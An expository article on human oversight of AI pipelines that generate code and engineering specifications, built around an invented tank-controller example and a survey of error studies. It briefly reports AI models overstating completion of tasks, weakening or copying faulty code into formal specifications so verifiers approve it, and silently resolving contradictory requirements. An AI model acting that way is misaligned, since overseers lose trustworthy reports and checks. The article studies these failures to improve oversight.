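# Human oversight of pipelines that generate code and technical specifications

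## What generation pipelines produce and how people oversee them

A generation pipeline is a chain of tools in which an AI model writes engineering material from a request, and later steps test it, approve it and put it to use. Each piece of material is called an *artefact*. It is often code, but it can also be a specification of what the code has to do, a test, a simulation model, a wiring drawing or a stress analysis. Until a few years ago, engineers wrote nearly all artefacts by hand and other engineers checked them. Now the model does much of the writing, but people still have to decide whether the result is fit to use.

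That decision is the core of human oversight. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) describes oversight as an expressly assigned task in which one or more people watch what an AI system does and produces, and step in when professional judgement, a set criterion or the law requires it. The paper concludes that approvals that have become routine provide no oversight, which would include those of an engineer who approves every change out of habit.

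### How much of the code AI writes

The companies that build AI models are also among their heaviest users, and some publish the share of their code that AI writes. In *Cloud Next '26*, Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), said that 75% of Google's new code in April 2026 was "AI-generated and approved by engineers", up from 50% the previous autumn. Anthropic reported in a paper that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage in February 2025 (The Next Web, *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*). Its stock-market filing gives a higher figure for September, more than 90% of contributions to the codebase (Business Standard, *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*).

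Both companies reported these numbers themselves, and both sell the tools being measured. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) pointed out that the filing never defines a "contribution", which could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes. Anthropic also concedes in the filing that no outside party has verified several of its operating metrics. The May figure for merged code and the September figure for contributions may therefore measure different things, so the rise from 80% to 90% is weak evidence of a trend. None of the percentages measures how much of the code was correct.

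The filing's figure for the average daily volume of code per engineer matters more for oversight. Business Standard reported that in the three months to the end of September, this volume was more than 45 times the 2024 level. Even if that overstates useful output several times over, output has grown faster than anyone's reading speed.

### From a stated need to a running controller

In an invented example, a team uses a pipeline to build a controller for a water tank. The owner wants the inlet valve to close when the level reaches 90%, or if either of two level sensors fails. The pipeline makes 200 changes a week, and 10% of them have a *defect*, meaning a fault that the owner would send back on seeing it.

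The work begins when the owner states a need in a written request, perhaps two sentences in a ticket. The owner bases the request on their knowledge of the plant. Only the owner can stop the work at this point, by correcting or withdrawing the request.

The model then turns the request into a specification, a list of statements exact enough to build and test from. For the tank, it writes that the valve shall close at 90% or if *both* sensors fail. The sentence is clear and testable, but the word "both" is wrong. The owner or a systems engineer can reject the specification, and fixing it at this stage would mean changing one word. In this example, they skim it and let it through.

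Next, a coding agent usually turns the specification into code, or into a drawing or model if the product is hardware. A coding agent is an AI model that can open files, run commands and try again without a person at every step. Here it produces a condition that closes the valve when the level is at least 90%, or when sensor A has failed *and* sensor B has failed. This condition translates the specification faithfully. The engineer running the agent can discard the result, but the compiler won't reject it because it follows the rules of the programming language.

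The testing stage takes the specification and the code and produces a list of passes and failures. The agent also writes the tests. One test raises the level to 90% and checks that the valve closes, another fails both sensors and checks the same, and a third fails only sensor A and checks that the valve stays open. All three pass. If one had failed, the change could have stopped there without human involvement, because many teams make the tests a *gate*, a check that an artefact must pass before it moves to the next stage. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) traces how software teams came to require working builds and passing tests before a human looks at a change. It cites one analysis in which more than 90% of the GitHub projects examined had set up services to run such checks.

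A reviewer then receives the change, the test results and usually a short description, and approves the change, rejects it or asks for more work. In software, this usually happens through a pull request, a proposed set of edits that must be approved before it enters the main codebase. Pull requests are a lighter descendant of formal inspection meetings, which Michael Fagan introduced in 1976. Those meetings had assigned roles, and Fagan reported that they could find most errors before testing began, in some cases up to 80%, as Kamalı and colleagues recount. Today a reviewer typically works alone, in a web page, and responds within hours or a day.

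The reviewer of the tank controller sees a small edit and a row of passed tests. Jarmak (2026) opens *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* with a similar scene and points out that it can leave much unknown, including whether the tests exercised the behaviour that matters and whether the reviewer saw the riskiest decisions. A reviewer's power to stop a change also depends on how the team has set up the pipeline. In Jarmak's account, an advisory review records a rejection but still allows the change to proceed, while a rejection at an effective gate blocks the next step.

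At release, the approved change becomes a new version running on the plant. A release manager or the plant's operator can hold it back. Finally, in operation, the running controller produces level readings, alarms and sometimes incident reports. Operators can close the valve by hand, and engineers can restore the previous version, but by then they are intervening late. One night sensor A fails, the valve stays open, and the tank keeps filling with only one sensor left to monitor its level. If that sensor reads low, the tank overflows.

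The table sets out what should happen, and what does happen, while the measured level is below 90%.

| Sensor A | Sensor B | What the owner wants | What specification, code and tests have |
|---|---|---|---|
| works | works | valve may stay open | valve may stay open |
| fails | works | valve closes | valve may stay open |
| works | fails | valve closes | valve may stay open |
| fails | fails | valve closes | valve closes |

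In the two middle rows, the controller has a dangerous *silent defect*, which is a defect that raises no error message and fails none of the checks provided. The third test is harmful because it will fail if somebody later corrects the code.

### How an AI generator differs from a compiler

Engineers already depend on a great deal of code that no person wrote or read. A compiler translates a program into machine instructions, which hardly anyone inspects. A template-based generator might take a table of sensor names and addresses and fill in the same fixed block of code for each row. An AI model also generates code, but treating it as another tool of this kind may be a mistake.

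A compiler or a template generator normally gives the same output for the same input, version and settings, so a test of the tool today is good evidence about its output next month. An AI model builds its text piece by piece and usually draws each piece at random from a set of likely continuations, so one request can lead to different programs. *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation* (2023) was the first systematic study of this effect. It tested the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions of ChatGPT five times on each programming task, and it warns that identical prompts can produce completely different responses. Those models are old now, but *The Illusion of Safety* (2026), which compares AI-written and human-written C++ code, still treats the variation as inherent. It uses three independent solutions per task from every model, because the rate of security faults in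 a single batch may not be typical of the model.

Variation is arguably a smaller problem than the lack of a standard for correct output. Even if a supplier fixed the random draws so that a request always produced the same program, no document would state which program that request should produce. C has a written standard, so if a C compiler turned an "or" into an "and", anyone could check the output against the standard and identify the bug, and the compiler's makers could fix it for every user at once. No such document covers a model that turns the owner's "either" into "both". Safety standards include a process called tool qualification, which lets engineers rely on some tools without fully checking the output if there is enough evidence about the tool. That evidence is much easier to gather for a compiler than for an AI generator. With an AI generator, somebody has to check every output,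 or enough of them to know how often they are wrong.

### What a check measures

The tank's tests ran properly and the code passed them, which showed that it met its specification. This kind of check is called *verification*. *Validation* means checking that the specification is what the owner needed. Nobody carried out validation on the tank code, and it would have failed if they had.

Any check also needs an *oracle*, meaning whatever decides whether an output is right. This can be an expected value, a stated property ("the valve is never open above 90%"), an older program that people trust, or an expert. The expected values in the tank's tests came from the faulty specification, so a thousand more tests from the same source would have passed too. Jarmak separates an inadequate oracle like this from problems in the test machinery, such as a check that never ran or ran on the wrong version.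 Logs can reveal problems in the machinery, but they show nothing unusual when the oracle is wrong.

An agent's own report that it has finished is also unreliable evidence that it has solved the task. In one set of trials that Jarmak describes, a model submitted work every time but solved the task in 44% of cases, according to an external oracle.

Three measures describe how well a check performs. Of the tank team's 200 weekly changes, 20 are defective. Suppose each of those has one defect, and an automated check finds 12 of the defects but also warns about 9 of the 180 sound changes. The check's *detection rate*, the share of defects it finds, is 60%. The nine mistaken warnings are *false alarms*, which take up reviewers' time just as the 12 correct ones do. If the team repairs the defects the check found and accepts everything else, eight *escaped defects* go into use that week, in 4% of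 the changes. A real team would see the 21 warnings but have no list of the 20 defects, so it couldn't directly calculate the check's detection rate.

### Three places for the person

In the most demanding arrangement, a person approves each artefact before it moves on. For the tank team, that means 200 approvals a week. If each takes 15 minutes, an assumed figure and not a generous one, the work takes 50 hours, more than one engineer's week. But because someone reviews every artefact, each defect has a chance of being caught. A reviewer who compared the specification with the owner's request could notice the word "both".

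Checking a sample takes less work. Twenty changes picked at random from the 200 would contain, on average, two of the 20 defective ones, so even a reviewer who caught every defect in the sample would leave about 18 in place. Sampling is more useful for measuring the defect rate. After some weeks the team has a rough estimate, and it can halt the pipeline if the rate rises.

The arrangement that takes the least human effort has a person act only on alarms. Defects then reach a person only if the automated checks catch them. The tank defect sets off none of these checks, so no person would look at it before the sensor failed.

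Researchers use the names for such arrangements inconsistently. In *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026), a person "in the loop" approves every consequential action before it runs, and a person "on the loop" watches alerts or a dashboard and intervenes on exceptions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a person "over the loop", who sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. In *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), the same phrase describes a much stricter arrangement, in which the agent writes and tests by itself but a human must approve each deployment. If a team promises oversight "over the loop", readers therefore can't tell from the phrase alone how much its people will review.

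What the person sees matters as much as how often they look. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong value inside one command, while an operator who sees every command may miss the one that matters among hundreds. If the agent asks for approval after it has already done something irreversible, the person is only being notified and has no control over the action.

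*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes approval of each action by a long-running agent as impossible by construction. That seems right, since an agent may take hundreds of actions to produce one change, but a person could still approve the finished change through a pull request. In practice, people appear to have settled on approving selected steps. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* examined a public collection of instructions for running agents in repeated cycles and found that 36% included human approval, mostly where an action was destructive, involved live systems or money, or reached outside the organisation.

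Survey answers suggest that many organisations combine the arrangements without having decided how. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. In the survey, 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code that the same agents wrote, and only 14% said their organisations have clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey, which is a reason to treat the numbers with some caution.

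In the same survey, Inc. Russia reported, 82% said that staff still check most or all AI-generated code by hand. These checks may not amount to approving each artefact, because 58% said they grasp only the general intent of the code, and 11% mainly check that it runs and passes its automated tests. A reviewer who checked only those two things would approve the tank controller. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system and neglect evidence against it, may partly explain these limited checks, as may the volume of code.

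## Errors in generated code

The harm an error in generated code does depends largely on when someone first notices it. A compiler rejects a misspelt variable name within seconds, but the error involving the word "both" in the hypothetical tank controller went unnoticed until a sensor failed at the plant. Other errors show up in between, when the program first runs, a test fails or a reviewer reads the change. A team can leave most of the early errors to automated tools, but the later ones usually need a person.

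Error rates also vary with the model, and published studies lag behind the tools engineers use. The academic studies below all date from 2026, but most of the models they tested came out between 2023 and 2025. The error rates they report are probably too high for the newest models, although the kinds of error seem to change more slowly.

### Errors at compilation

A program fails to compile when it breaks the rules of its language, for instance by using an undeclared variable or passing text to a function that needs a number. AI models often make these mistakes by leaving something out. In one C++ example, GPT-4.1-mini used a particular integer type but omitted the line that loads its definition, though every line it did write looks normal.

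*Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) examined solutions to 1,651 programming-contest problems in C, C++, Java and Rust, written by seven models: GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-oss 120B, DeepSeek-Coder-v2 and three versions of Qwen2.5. The researchers kept only the 86,726 programs that failed, of which 52,669 did not compile and 34,057 hit an error while running. They used GPT-4.1-mini to sort the errors by cause and checked its labels against those that two experts had given 600 programs by hand. The model matched the experts exactly in 81% to 91% of cases, depending on the language and the type of error, so small differences between classes of error mean little.

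The table shows the main classes of error as shares of each language's errors, for models given a plain request. An import is a line that loads code from a library.

| Error | C++ | C | Java | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing import (share of compilation errors) | 57% | 36% | 8% | 21% |
| Mismatched types (share of compilation errors) | 20% | 22% | 43% | 43% |
| Item outside a list's bounds (share of run-time errors) | 60% | 51% | 46% | 28% |
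| Number too large for its storage (share of run-time errors) | 4% | 5% | 5% | 44% |
| Mishandled input (share of run-time errors) | 4% | 1% | 26% | 22% |

The study contains only failed programs, so these figures don't measure how often a model fails. Missing imports are common in C and C++ partly because those languages require an import for almost everything, even printing a line of text, which gives a model more chances to omit one.

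The number of errors varied widely between models. On the C++ problems, Qwen2.5 14B's code had 2,486 compilation errors, while GPT-oss 120B's had 102, only one of which was a missing import. Coding agents can compile their own code and try again, so many of these errors never reach a person.

A successful build is still weak evidence that the program is right. Nogueira and colleagues gave most of the models the error messages and up to two further attempts. Missing imports disappeared in about 80% of cases, but the program then passed all its tests in only 12%. In the rest, fixing the compilation error exposed another fault.

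### Errors at run time

A run-time error stops a program that compiled successfully. The most common kind in the study occurs when a program tries to access a position that doesn't exist in a list. In one Java example, a loop read the item two places back in a list, so early in the loop it tried to read item −1. The model had written the general rule correctly but hadn't handled the first items, which have nothing two places before them. A program like this can run many times before an input triggers the fault.

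Rust's debug mode stops the program when a number outgrows its storage, whereas C, C++ and Java continue with a wrong value, so Rust's high figure for oversized numbers (44%) doesn't mean that models are worse at arithmetic in Rust. Similarly, Java and Rust programs tend to crash on mishandled input, while the usual input functions in C and C++ skip over the mismatch and produce a wrong answer. A low crash rate in C++ may therefore hide more errors than a high one in Rust. Teams can turn some silent defects into crashes by switching on the strictest available checks during testing.

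In Python, which has no comparable compilation step, even a missing import shows up only when the program runs. In *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code*, Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues (2026) examined 100 Python files generated by models including Mistral and DeepSeek and found at least one library error in 84 of them. Of the 228 errors, 93 gave the wrong location for an existing component, and 79 were missing imports. Another 28 involved inventions, such as "OpenAIGym", a component that OpenAI's library does not contain. The rest were outdated or unused imports.

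The 84% is probably far above the rate for ordinary software, because all the programs used frameworks for building AI agents, such as LangChain and AutoGen, whose developers reorganise them often. A model learns a component's location from old code, and the developers may have moved it since. The researchers then built a system that looks up current documentation and checks the result. On 300 tasks, it cut library errors by 38% for GPT-5 and 55% for Mistral, leaving most of GPT-5's errors in place.

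Generated code that refers to a nonexistent package is a security risk as well as a nuisance. Anyone could publish a harmful package under the invented name, and a pipeline that automatically installs missing packages would then run it. Checking that the name exists in a public index would not help, because the harmful package would already be listed there.

Documentation also failed to solve the problem when library interfaces, the rules for calling a library's functions, changed. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked 11 models to write code using 270 recent changes to Python libraries. The models were GPT-4o mini and versions of DeepSeek-Coder, Code Llama and DeepSeek-R1, all with training data from before December 2023. With only a short description of each change, the models adopted it in 75% of their answers, and 42.55% of those answers ran. Full documentation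 raised the figures to 93% and 66.36%. Multiplying each pair gives the share of all answers that both adopted the change and ran, which is about 32% without full documentation and 62% with it.

Models had more trouble with changes to existing functions than with new functions, probably because they had seen the old versions many times in training and reproduced them even when the prompt included the new rules. Asking the models to reason first and then check their own code raised the share of code that ran from 66% to about 74%. Current models should do better, since all of the models tested are old and most are small. However, the study counted any code that ran as a success, whether or not it did anything useful.

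### Errors that need a test

Code can run without an error message and still do the wrong thing. Nogueira and colleagues excluded such programs, and those that ran too slowly, because judging them requires knowing what the program was meant to do. The 86,726 errors in their study are therefore the easiest kind to detect. The invented tank controller compiles and runs, so it would not have appeared in the study.

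The error in the tank's code was a misread requirement. Other wrong programs fail to handle a corner case, an unusual situation that the request may never have mentioned. Suppose one of the tank's sensors loses power and reports a level of 0% instead of a fault. Code that relies on this reading could leave the valve open. A human programmer might have asked the owner what to do, but a model often guesses.

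Onagh and Nayebi (2026), in *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, tested how far a better specification prevents such errors. In their study, 72 people used ChatGPT-4o to solve one of two small Python tasks, such as suggesting free times for a meeting. A third started straight away. Another third first filled in a short template covering the goal, inputs, outputs and acceptance criteria. The last third had to write a much fuller specification, including what must always hold, what must never happen, the edge cases and how to choose between equally good answers. The researchers then ran 33 hidden tests on each program.

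Programs failed 21.5 of the tests on average with no written specification, 19.7 with the short template and 11.4 with the full one. The failure rate fell most for rules that must always hold, from 93% to 31%. Edge-case failures fell from 48% to 31%. Only one of the 72 programs passed every test.

The direct comparison between groups is statistically strong. An adjusted model still put failures at about half with the full specification, but the effect was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The hidden tests also included "plausible domain rules" that the task descriptions did not spell out. The high failure rates therefore partly reflect how well ChatGPT-4o guessed the researchers' rules and are a poor guide to its general programming ability.

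The practical advice is still sensible. For the tank, the owner could write "the valve is never open while either sensor has failed", a requirement that the model can build to and the tester can check. A template with fields only for a goal and some inputs might never prompt the owner to write that sentence.

Participants also predicted how many hidden tests their first programs would pass. Those without a specification overestimated by 23 percentage points, and those with the full specification underestimated by 22. The second group erred in the safer direction but by about as much, although Onagh and Nayebi describe its estimates as better calibrated.

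The researchers then added a requirement and asked for a revision. Eight of the 72 revised programs failed at least one hidden test that the original had passed. These are too few to compare the three groups, but they show that a model can break working code while adding to it. Rerunning the old tests after every change is an easy way to detect this.

### Errors left for a reviewer

Insecure code usually does what the owner asked, so it passes ordinary tests. A typical example is a program that builds an operating-system command by pasting in a file name that a user typed. The program works with ordinary file names, but if someone types a file name followed by a second command, the computer runs both commands. Models write code like this partly because they reproduce common patterns, including shortcuts that were harmless in small demonstrations.

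*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) is the largest comparison with human code. The researchers took 787,562 human-written Python, Java and C functions from open-source projects and had three models rewrite each one from its description. The models were DeepSeek-Coder 33B, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B and a third that varied by language, GPT-3.5 for Python and Java and gpt-oss 20B for C. Static analysis tools, which look for suspicious patterns without running the code, examined every version. The table gives the share of functions with at least one security finding.

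| Language | Human | OpenAI model | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 5.6% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 5.7% |
| Java | 3.0% | 8.2% | 19.6% | 6.1% |
| C | 8.9% | 9.4% | 9.1% | 6.7% |

Counting by function makes the models look better than counting by line would, because their functions were only about half as long as the human ones. A rough calculation from the average lengths suggests that GPT-3.5's Python had about three times as many security findings per line as the human code. Improta and colleagues suspect that the models' code is short partly because it leaves out error handling and input checks.

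Code length also matters for the one result that favours the models. In C, the human code had more high-severity findings than any model's code, mainly because of buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory it reserved. Per line, however, only gpt-oss has a lower rate than the human code. Qwen's rate is about the same as the human one, and DeepSeek's is about three times as high.

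The researchers also tested a much newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, on 600 tasks where the earlier models had produced many findings. On ordinary code quality it matched the human programmers, with 933 findings against their 947. It was still behind on security, with at least one finding in 30.2% of tasks, compared with 22.7% for the human code. Most of the gap was in Python (28.0% against 15.5%). The difference was borderline in C and not significant in Java. These tasks were unusually difficult, so the rates do not apply to everyday code, but the weaknesses were familiar ones, including the pasted-in command.

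All these figures count suspicious patterns that nobody tried to exploit, so some would be false alarms. The findings on ordinary quality are even weaker evidence of real defects. Nearly half of the quality findings in human-written Python came from a single rule against using parts of a program marked as internal, which programmers often do on purpose.

Reviewers also have to catch code that duplicates or ignores the system around it. Suppose the invented tank project already has a function that checks whether a sensor has failed, with a five-second delay so that a brief dropout doesn't count. An agent that hasn't read that function might write a second one with no delay. Both would pass their own tests, but if the alarm screen used one and the valve used the other, a brief dropout would count as a sensor failure in only one of them.

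The two largest studies can't show how common this is, because one used self-contained contest problems and the other used isolated functions. Improta and colleagues did find a related pattern, in which models often wrote functions that take an argument and never use it. The tools found this 17,435 times in human C code and 87,606 times in DeepSeek's. In a real system, the unused argument might be a safety limit that the caller expected the function to respect.

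### The claim of 1.7 times more issues

A popular figure for the quality of AI code comes from CodeRabbit, the review-tool company that sponsored the LeadDev survey, which announced in December 2025 that AI-written code produces about 1.7 times more issues than human code. Its *State of AI vs Human Code Generation Report* compared 320 AI-co-written open-source pull requests with 150 written by humans alone. According to ITPro's *AI is creating more software flaws*, pull requests averaged 10.83 issues with AI and 6.45 without, a ratio of about 1.7.

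ADI Pod's *Why AI Code Has 1.7x More Bugs* (2026) describes the issues behind the 1.7x figure as review findings, which need not be defects. Help Net Security's *AI code looks fine until the review starts* lists readability problems, which were more than three times as common with AI, and formatting problems, which were nearly three times as common. Excluding these would not close the gap, because findings about logic and correctness were also about 75% more common.

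CodeRabbit calculated its rates per pull request, so size could explain some or all of the difference. If the AI pull requests were 1.7 times as long and had the same number of issues per line, the ratio would be the same. ADI Pod adds that the comparison did not control for task difficulty or the contributor's experience. ITPro reported that CodeRabbit conceded it was hard to check who had written what. Unmarked AI code in the human group may, however, have made the gap look smaller than it is.

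The study by Improta and colleagues is better controlled, because the humans and models all wrote the same functions, and it doesn't support a single ratio of AI to human issues. In Java, the tools found at least one quality issue in 34% of the human functions, 27% of Qwen's and 70% of DeepSeek's. The choice of model mattered more than whether the author was a machine. CodeRabbit's ratio of 1.7 is reasonable evidence that reviewers had more issues to deal with in those AI pull requests, but a team should not use it to predict its own defect rate.

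### Errors that wait for operation

Some errors appear only under conditions that tests and reviewers rarely recreate. In the invented tank system, the code might check that the valve is in automatic mode, then command it to open. If an operator switches to manual and closes the valve between those two steps, the command reopens it. The steps may be a few milliseconds apart, so the fault could stay hidden for years. Programmers call this a race condition because the result depends on which action happens first.

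Generated code seems to be prone to concurrency faults, which are mistakes in coordinating things that happen at once. In the C functions, Improta and colleagues counted 3,089 findings for race conditions in the human code, 3,739 in Qwen's, 5,231 in gpt-oss's and 6,593 in DeepSeek's. Claude Opus 4.8 had 18 on its 200 C tasks, against nine for the human code, but those counts are too small to rely on. Help Net Security reports that concurrency mistakes were also close to twice as common in CodeRabbit's AI pull requests.

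Faults under load occur when a program works on a small amount of data but fails on a large one. A controller that keeps every sensor reading in memory would pass a ten-minute test but might crash after several months. In Python, the tools found 1,631 cases of code with no limit on resource use in the human-written functions, 6,887 in GPT-3.5's and 7,987 in DeepSeek's.

Time alone can also trigger an error. If the tank controller counts milliseconds in a signed 32-bit number, the count passes its maximum after about 25 days and typically becomes negative. Any rule that depends on elapsed time then stops working. A Rust program built in debug mode would halt at that moment, but a Java program would continue with the wrong number.

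The final table lists the earliest stage at which each class of error normally becomes visible, with a low-effort check for it. The choice of checks is a judgement, because none of the studies compared how much effort different checks take.

| Error class | First visible stage | Cheapest check |
|---|---|---|
| Missing import, undeclared name or mismatched type | Compilation; run time in Python | Build or load the program after every change |
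| Invented package or outdated library call | Run time in Python, sometimes only when a rare branch runs | Install from an approved list and run with the project's exact library versions |
| Item outside a list's bounds or mishandled input | Run time, on particular inputs | Try empty, very short and badly formatted inputs |
| Number too large for its storage | Run time with strict checks; otherwise often operation | Switch on overflow checks in test builds |
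| Missing corner case | Tests, if somebody thought of the case | Ask the owner what must always and never happen, and test those rules |
| Misread requirement | Tests, if the expected results come from the owner; otherwise review or operation | Compare a few worked examples with the original request |
| Insecure pattern | Review | Run a static security scanner before the reviewer starts |
| Code that duplicates or ignores the surrounding system | Review | Search the project for existing functions that do the same job |
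| Race condition | Operation | Run a race detector where the language has one, and review code that shares data |
| Failure under load or over time | Operation | Run a long test with realistic volumes and a simulated clock |

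## Errors in generated specifications, control logic and design documents

A specification doesn't run, so the tools that catch most coding errors can't detect its errors. The invented tank specification has "both" where the owner's request has "either", yet an engineer could build from it without difficulty. Only someone who compares it with the request or knows how the plant works could notice the mistake.

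An error in a specification gets harder to notice as the work goes on, because later stages treat the specification as the standard. A coding error usually creates a mismatch with the specification that a careful reviewer can find, but when the specification itself is wrong, the code, the tests and perhaps an operator's manual all agree with it.

### Types of specification error

The table gives an invented example of each common type, using the tank.

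| Error | Owner's request or source | Generated specification |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted requirement | Close at 90%, or if either sensor fails | "The valve shall close at 90%." |
| Added requirement | Nothing about reopening | "The valve shall reopen automatically below 80%." |
| Changed meaning | Close if either sensor fails | "The valve shall close if both sensors fail." |
| Vague or untestable wording | Close at 90% | "The valve shall close promptly at a high level." |
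| Wrong unit or tolerance | Close at 90% | "The valve shall close at 90% ± 10%", which allows a full tank |
| Contradiction between clauses | Close if either sensor fails | One clause closes the valve if either sensor fails; another keeps it open while one still works |
| Invented citation | No standard named | "As required by" a clause that does not exist in a real standard |
| Broken link to the source | The sensor rule is in ticket 12 | The sensor requirement cites ticket 21, which is about the pump |

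A reviewer needs two checks to find all of these errors. An omitted requirement leaves no wrong sentence to notice, so the reviewer must start from the owner's request and look for each item in the specification. To find added requirements and invented citations, the reviewer must start from each generated statement and look for its source. An added requirement such as automatic reopening might even be a good idea, but the owner never decided that water should start flowing again with nobody watching.

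Vague wording in a specification causes problems later, when the code is written and tested. For example, nobody can write a test for "promptly", so the coding agent picks a number of seconds itself, and the tests then check the code against that number.

Contradictions sometimes come from the person who made the request. *Understanding and Mitigating Errors of LLM-Generated RTL Code* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a circuit-design task that first called for detecting any change in a signal, then only changes from 0 to 1. The AI model built the second version, but the reference solution followed the first, so the model's answer failed the benchmark. When a model follows one clause without reporting the conflict, the customer is left unaware of it.

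A reviewer needs a copy of a standard to check a citation to it, and many standards cost money. A reviewer without a copy may accept a clause number because it looks plausible. Wrong links to a project's own records can look just as plausible. Dąbrowski, Mallya and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Requirements Engineering*, had AI models link the goals of the Rust programming-language project to developers' discussions of them. In a pilot, the researchers often had to read the surrounding messages to tell whether a plausible link was real.

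Links to exact sentences are easier to check than links to whole documents. The system in *A Progressive Approach to Synthesizable RTL Design Generation Using LLMs* (2026) requires the model to link every behaviour of a circuit to a verbatim sentence from the original description before writing any code. In the tank's specification, this would put the owner's "either" next to the model's "both". Software can confirm that the quoted sentence exists, but a person still has to judge whether it supports the requirement.

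### Clarity and fidelity

Readers tend to take clear writing as a sign of careful work. Generated requirements give them little reason to. Dąbrowski and colleagues gave five models 90 reviews of mobile apps and asked for a requirements document based on them. One of the researchers then scored the results from 1 to 5. The average was 3.8 for clarity and 3.0 for fidelity, which measured how many requirements the model had made up. (The individual fidelity scores in the paper average closer to 3.2.)

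The 0.8 gap between the clarity and fidelity scores means little by itself, because clarity was a judgement and fidelity was a rescaled proportion. There was also only one evaluator. The models were Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral, Gemma 2 and Phi-3 Mini, all from 2023 or 2024 and small enough to run on a desktop computer. Current models probably invent fewer requirements as a result.

Of the five models, Phi-3 Mini wrote the least clear documents and the most faithful ones. The other four scored 3 for fidelity under every prompt, while their clarity ranged from 3 to 5. In this small sample, a reviewer could not have identified the documents with fewer invented requirements by the quality of their writing. A second AI model could grade the requirements instead, but it would need the app reviews as well as the finished document.

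### Formal specifications

A formal specification states in logical notation what must be true before and after a piece of code runs. A program called a verifier then tries to prove that the code meets the specification for every possible input, which ordinary tests can rarely do. Formal specifications take skill and time to write, so engineers have a strong incentive to have an AI model write them.

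A verifier can prove a useless statement as easily as a useful one. Suppose a model writes a formal specification for the tank's faulty code. If the specification states that the valve is closed whenever either sensor has failed, the proof fails and exposes the fault. If it states only that the valve is always open or closed, it is too weak, and the proof succeeds because any code would satisfy it. The model might also read the code and state that the valve closes exactly when the level reaches 90% or both sensors have failed. That proof also succeeds, because the model has copied the fault into the specification.

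Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, measured how often these things happen. They collected 500 correct and 903 incorrect C programs that human contestants had written for 500 programming-contest problems. Three models wrote specifications, each given a problem in plain language and one of the programs, with no hint of whether the program was correct. The researchers then ran the verifier and sorted the specifications for incorrect programs by running each against up to 40 test cases.

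| Specification written for an incorrect program | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful: the proof fails and exposes the fault | 222 | 235 | 219 |
| Wrong: the proof fails, but the specification doesn't match the problem | 103 | 156 | 109 |
| Misled: the proof succeeds because the specification follows the faulty code | 48 | 27 | 36 |
| Weak: the proof succeeds because the specification demands too little | 35 | 6 | 33 |
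| Not reliably classified | 82 | 303 | 116 |
| Invalid notation | 413 | 176 | 390 |
| Total | 903 | 903 | 903 |

Each model wrote a faithful specification for about a quarter of the incorrect programs. The figure for GPT-5.5 is the least certain because its specifications were often too complicated for the automatic method to classify. When people examined 50 of them, they judged 15 to be faithful, while the automatic method had counted seven. Even if all 303 unclassified specifications were faithful, GPT-5.5's rate would be just under 60%.

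The misled and weak specifications are the most dangerous, because they let the verifier approve faulty code. Together they make up 185 of the 2,709 attempts, or about 7%. In 111 of those cases the model had followed the faulty code.

A failed proof is also poor evidence that the code is wrong. When the models received a correct program and its problem, the verifier completed a proof in only 277 of 1,500 attempts, or 18%. If the invented tank team's code behaved like these contest programs, its 180 sound changes a week would yield about 33 proofs and its 20 defective changes would yield one or two. A proof would be useful, because a change with one would have about a 4% chance of being defective, compared with 10% for all changes. But about 165 changes a week would have no proof, and most of them would be sound.

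Withholding the problem from the models raised the share of correct programs with a proof to 23%. One problem defined a growing diamond of cells step by step, and a correct program calculated its size with a single formula. Given only the program, GPT-5.5 copied the formula into the specification, and the verifier completed the proof immediately. When it also had the problem, GPT-5.5 wrote out the step-by-step definition, which was arguably more faithful, but the verifier couldn't complete the proof. A team that chose its method by counting proofs would withhold the owner's request from the models, although it is the only document that could expose the word "both".

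With a two-stage prompt and repeated revisions based on feedback from the verifier, the share of faithful specifications for incorrect programs rose only from 25% to 29%. GPT-5.5 did slightly worse after the revisions. On a subset of the programs, asking GPT-5.5 to reason about the code in plain language worked much better. The model accepted 87.5% of the correct programs and 6.4% of the incorrect ones.

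Models can also weaken a specification in order to finish a proof. *TrustedCode* (Danial and Khan, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on translating ten small Python functions into a language for formal proofs, with up to ten attempts at each. The model could not prove very complex conditions and fell back on the simplest specification available. Ten functions are too few to estimate a failure rate, but the result suggests that someone should read the final specification after a long series of repairs, although people can misjudge specifications too.

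Wang and colleagues switched off the models' extended reasoning, so the same models might do better in normal use. But the test may also have been easier than industrial work, since contest problems are usually more precise than industrial requests and the programs averaged only 33 lines. I expect the misled specifications to be the most persistent problem, because the faulty code is part of the model's input when it writes them.

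### Industrial control code

Factories and water plants commonly use programmable logic controllers (PLCs), industrial computers that repeatedly read their sensors, run a program and set their outputs. Each pass is called a scan. The tank's controller would probably be a PLC.

*Compilation Is Not Correctness* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 301 PLC programming tasks and checked every program's outputs against those of a reference program after each scan. Across four generation methods, 84% of the programs compiled but only 72% behaved correctly. Two PLC engineers had reviewed the written requirements, so the models probably had better instructions than most owners provide.

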